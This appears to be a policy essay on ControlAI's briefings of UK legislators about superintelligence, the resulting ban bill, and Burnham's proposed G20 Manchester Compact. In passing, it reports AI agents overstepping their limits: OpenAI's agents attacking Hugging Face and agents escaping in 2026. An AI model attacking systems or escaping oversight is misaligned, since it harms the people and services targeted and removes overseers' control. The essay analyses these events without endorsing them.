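ControlAI began briefing British legislators in the autumn of 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. It sent cold requests for meetings, explained the risk of extinction in person, and asked each legislator to support a short public statement. The statement cites experts who want to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first staff and MPs to see the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

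By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to legislators and the rest to their staff. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for the House of Lords and 22% for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. Once there were 40 or 50, they began to introduce their colleagues and recruitment sped up.

lgonza and a co-author report in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that ControlAI had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. About three staff had sought British legislators' support for 16 months. That is nearly eight signatures a month, twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 legislators in about five and a half years. The comparison comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose.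 It also measures signatures, which are easier to get than laws. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign had a climate bill in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign started, though far more people already accepted that climate change was a problem.

The campaign is a fair test of whether legislators who hear about superintelligence want to build it first. Many of those who took a public position wanted to stop it. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that an arms race would endanger the countries leading it, because they could lose control of their own military systems. He understood that the winner is in danger too, which is the point Grace found people had most trouble keeping in mind. However, only about half of the legislators who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Nobody has published what the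 other half concluded, and anyone who left wanting a British superintelligence would be among them.

ControlAI has repeated the method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, and the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits ControlAI's work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Two people from ControlAI testified, as did Max Tegmark and MIRI's Malo Bourgon. The hearings are a concrete result, but many of the witnesses already agreed with the campaign.

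The campaign in Britain has produced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI wrote and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round human authorities. This definition avoids having to measure intelligence, but a court might not know whether a system met it until it was too late, so the bill would also restrict "precursors". More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government help.

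Companies have concentrated on ministers, who have more power than most MPs. lgonza's post counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it:

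- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These go further on openness than the White House accord, because the public would also learn about the risks. Like the accord, they do not limit how fast developers may go.

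ControlAI started its briefings two years before Burnham's speech, but the timing doesn't show that the briefings caused the speech. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. Burnham took over in July, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since then, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the days before he spoke, a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he said AI tools had enabled it. He had also talked to Amodei and Hassabis, and he cited the letter from the institute.

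By his own account, the government's scientists and the heads of AI companies influenced him most. García Martínez herself says visible harms and the speed of AI development helped her campaign. ControlAI wrote the Sobel bill, so its influence there is certain. Its influence on Burnham is plausible but much harder to show, and his government rejected its main demand. The institute has a stronger claim to have influenced him, and it exists partly because of the warnings of 2023.

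Burnham has put his effort into international principles, and by September his government had made no move towards a British AI bill, according to Mondaq. A good reason to seek international agreement first is that most frontier developers are American, and a British law would not bind what they do in the United States. But Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, hours before Burnham proposed one there, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The G20 summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham has said the world can't wait until then to act.

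Britain also has some power over the companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the government could make openness a condition of doing business in the country, as one executive proposed in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Companies might respond by offering fewer models in Britain, but they would lose customers. British officials have already threatened to legislate if AI companies are not open about new models, and the threat would be more credible if a bill existed.

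### Caution, or no developer to protect

Britain took a close interest in AGI for more than three years without joining the race to build it. This may be because the warnings made its leaders cautious, or because Britain lacked the means to compete after Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

The list of countries that signed the Finnish declaration supports the second explanation. More than 20 governments wanted mandatory testing, but the United States and China, which have nearly all the leading developers, did not sign. Germany's record also supports it. In November 2023, when Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral hoped to compete with American companies, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules on foundation models in the European Union's AI Act. Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete in 2024, and by 2026 Germany was asking for mandatory tests. The escaped agents of 2026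 may also have changed German minds, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Britain has not been cautious about AI in general either. In January 2025 the government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan that barely mentioned safety, and it later set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That sum is tiny next to the $500 billion planned for Stargate, so Britain could hardly afford a serious attempt at AGI.

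Lack of a developer can't explain everything, though, since many countries without one did nothing comparable in 2023. Ministers talked about national capability when they announced the original £100 million, which would have paid for roughly one training run on the scale of GPT-4. Altman said that run had cost more than $100 million. After company heads and researchers told ministers about the danger, they spent the money on testing other people's models instead. One training run would not have made Britain a contender, so the warnings probably did not prevent a British AGI. But they did help turn a modest industrial project into a safety institute, at a time when Britain gave up very little by making that choice.
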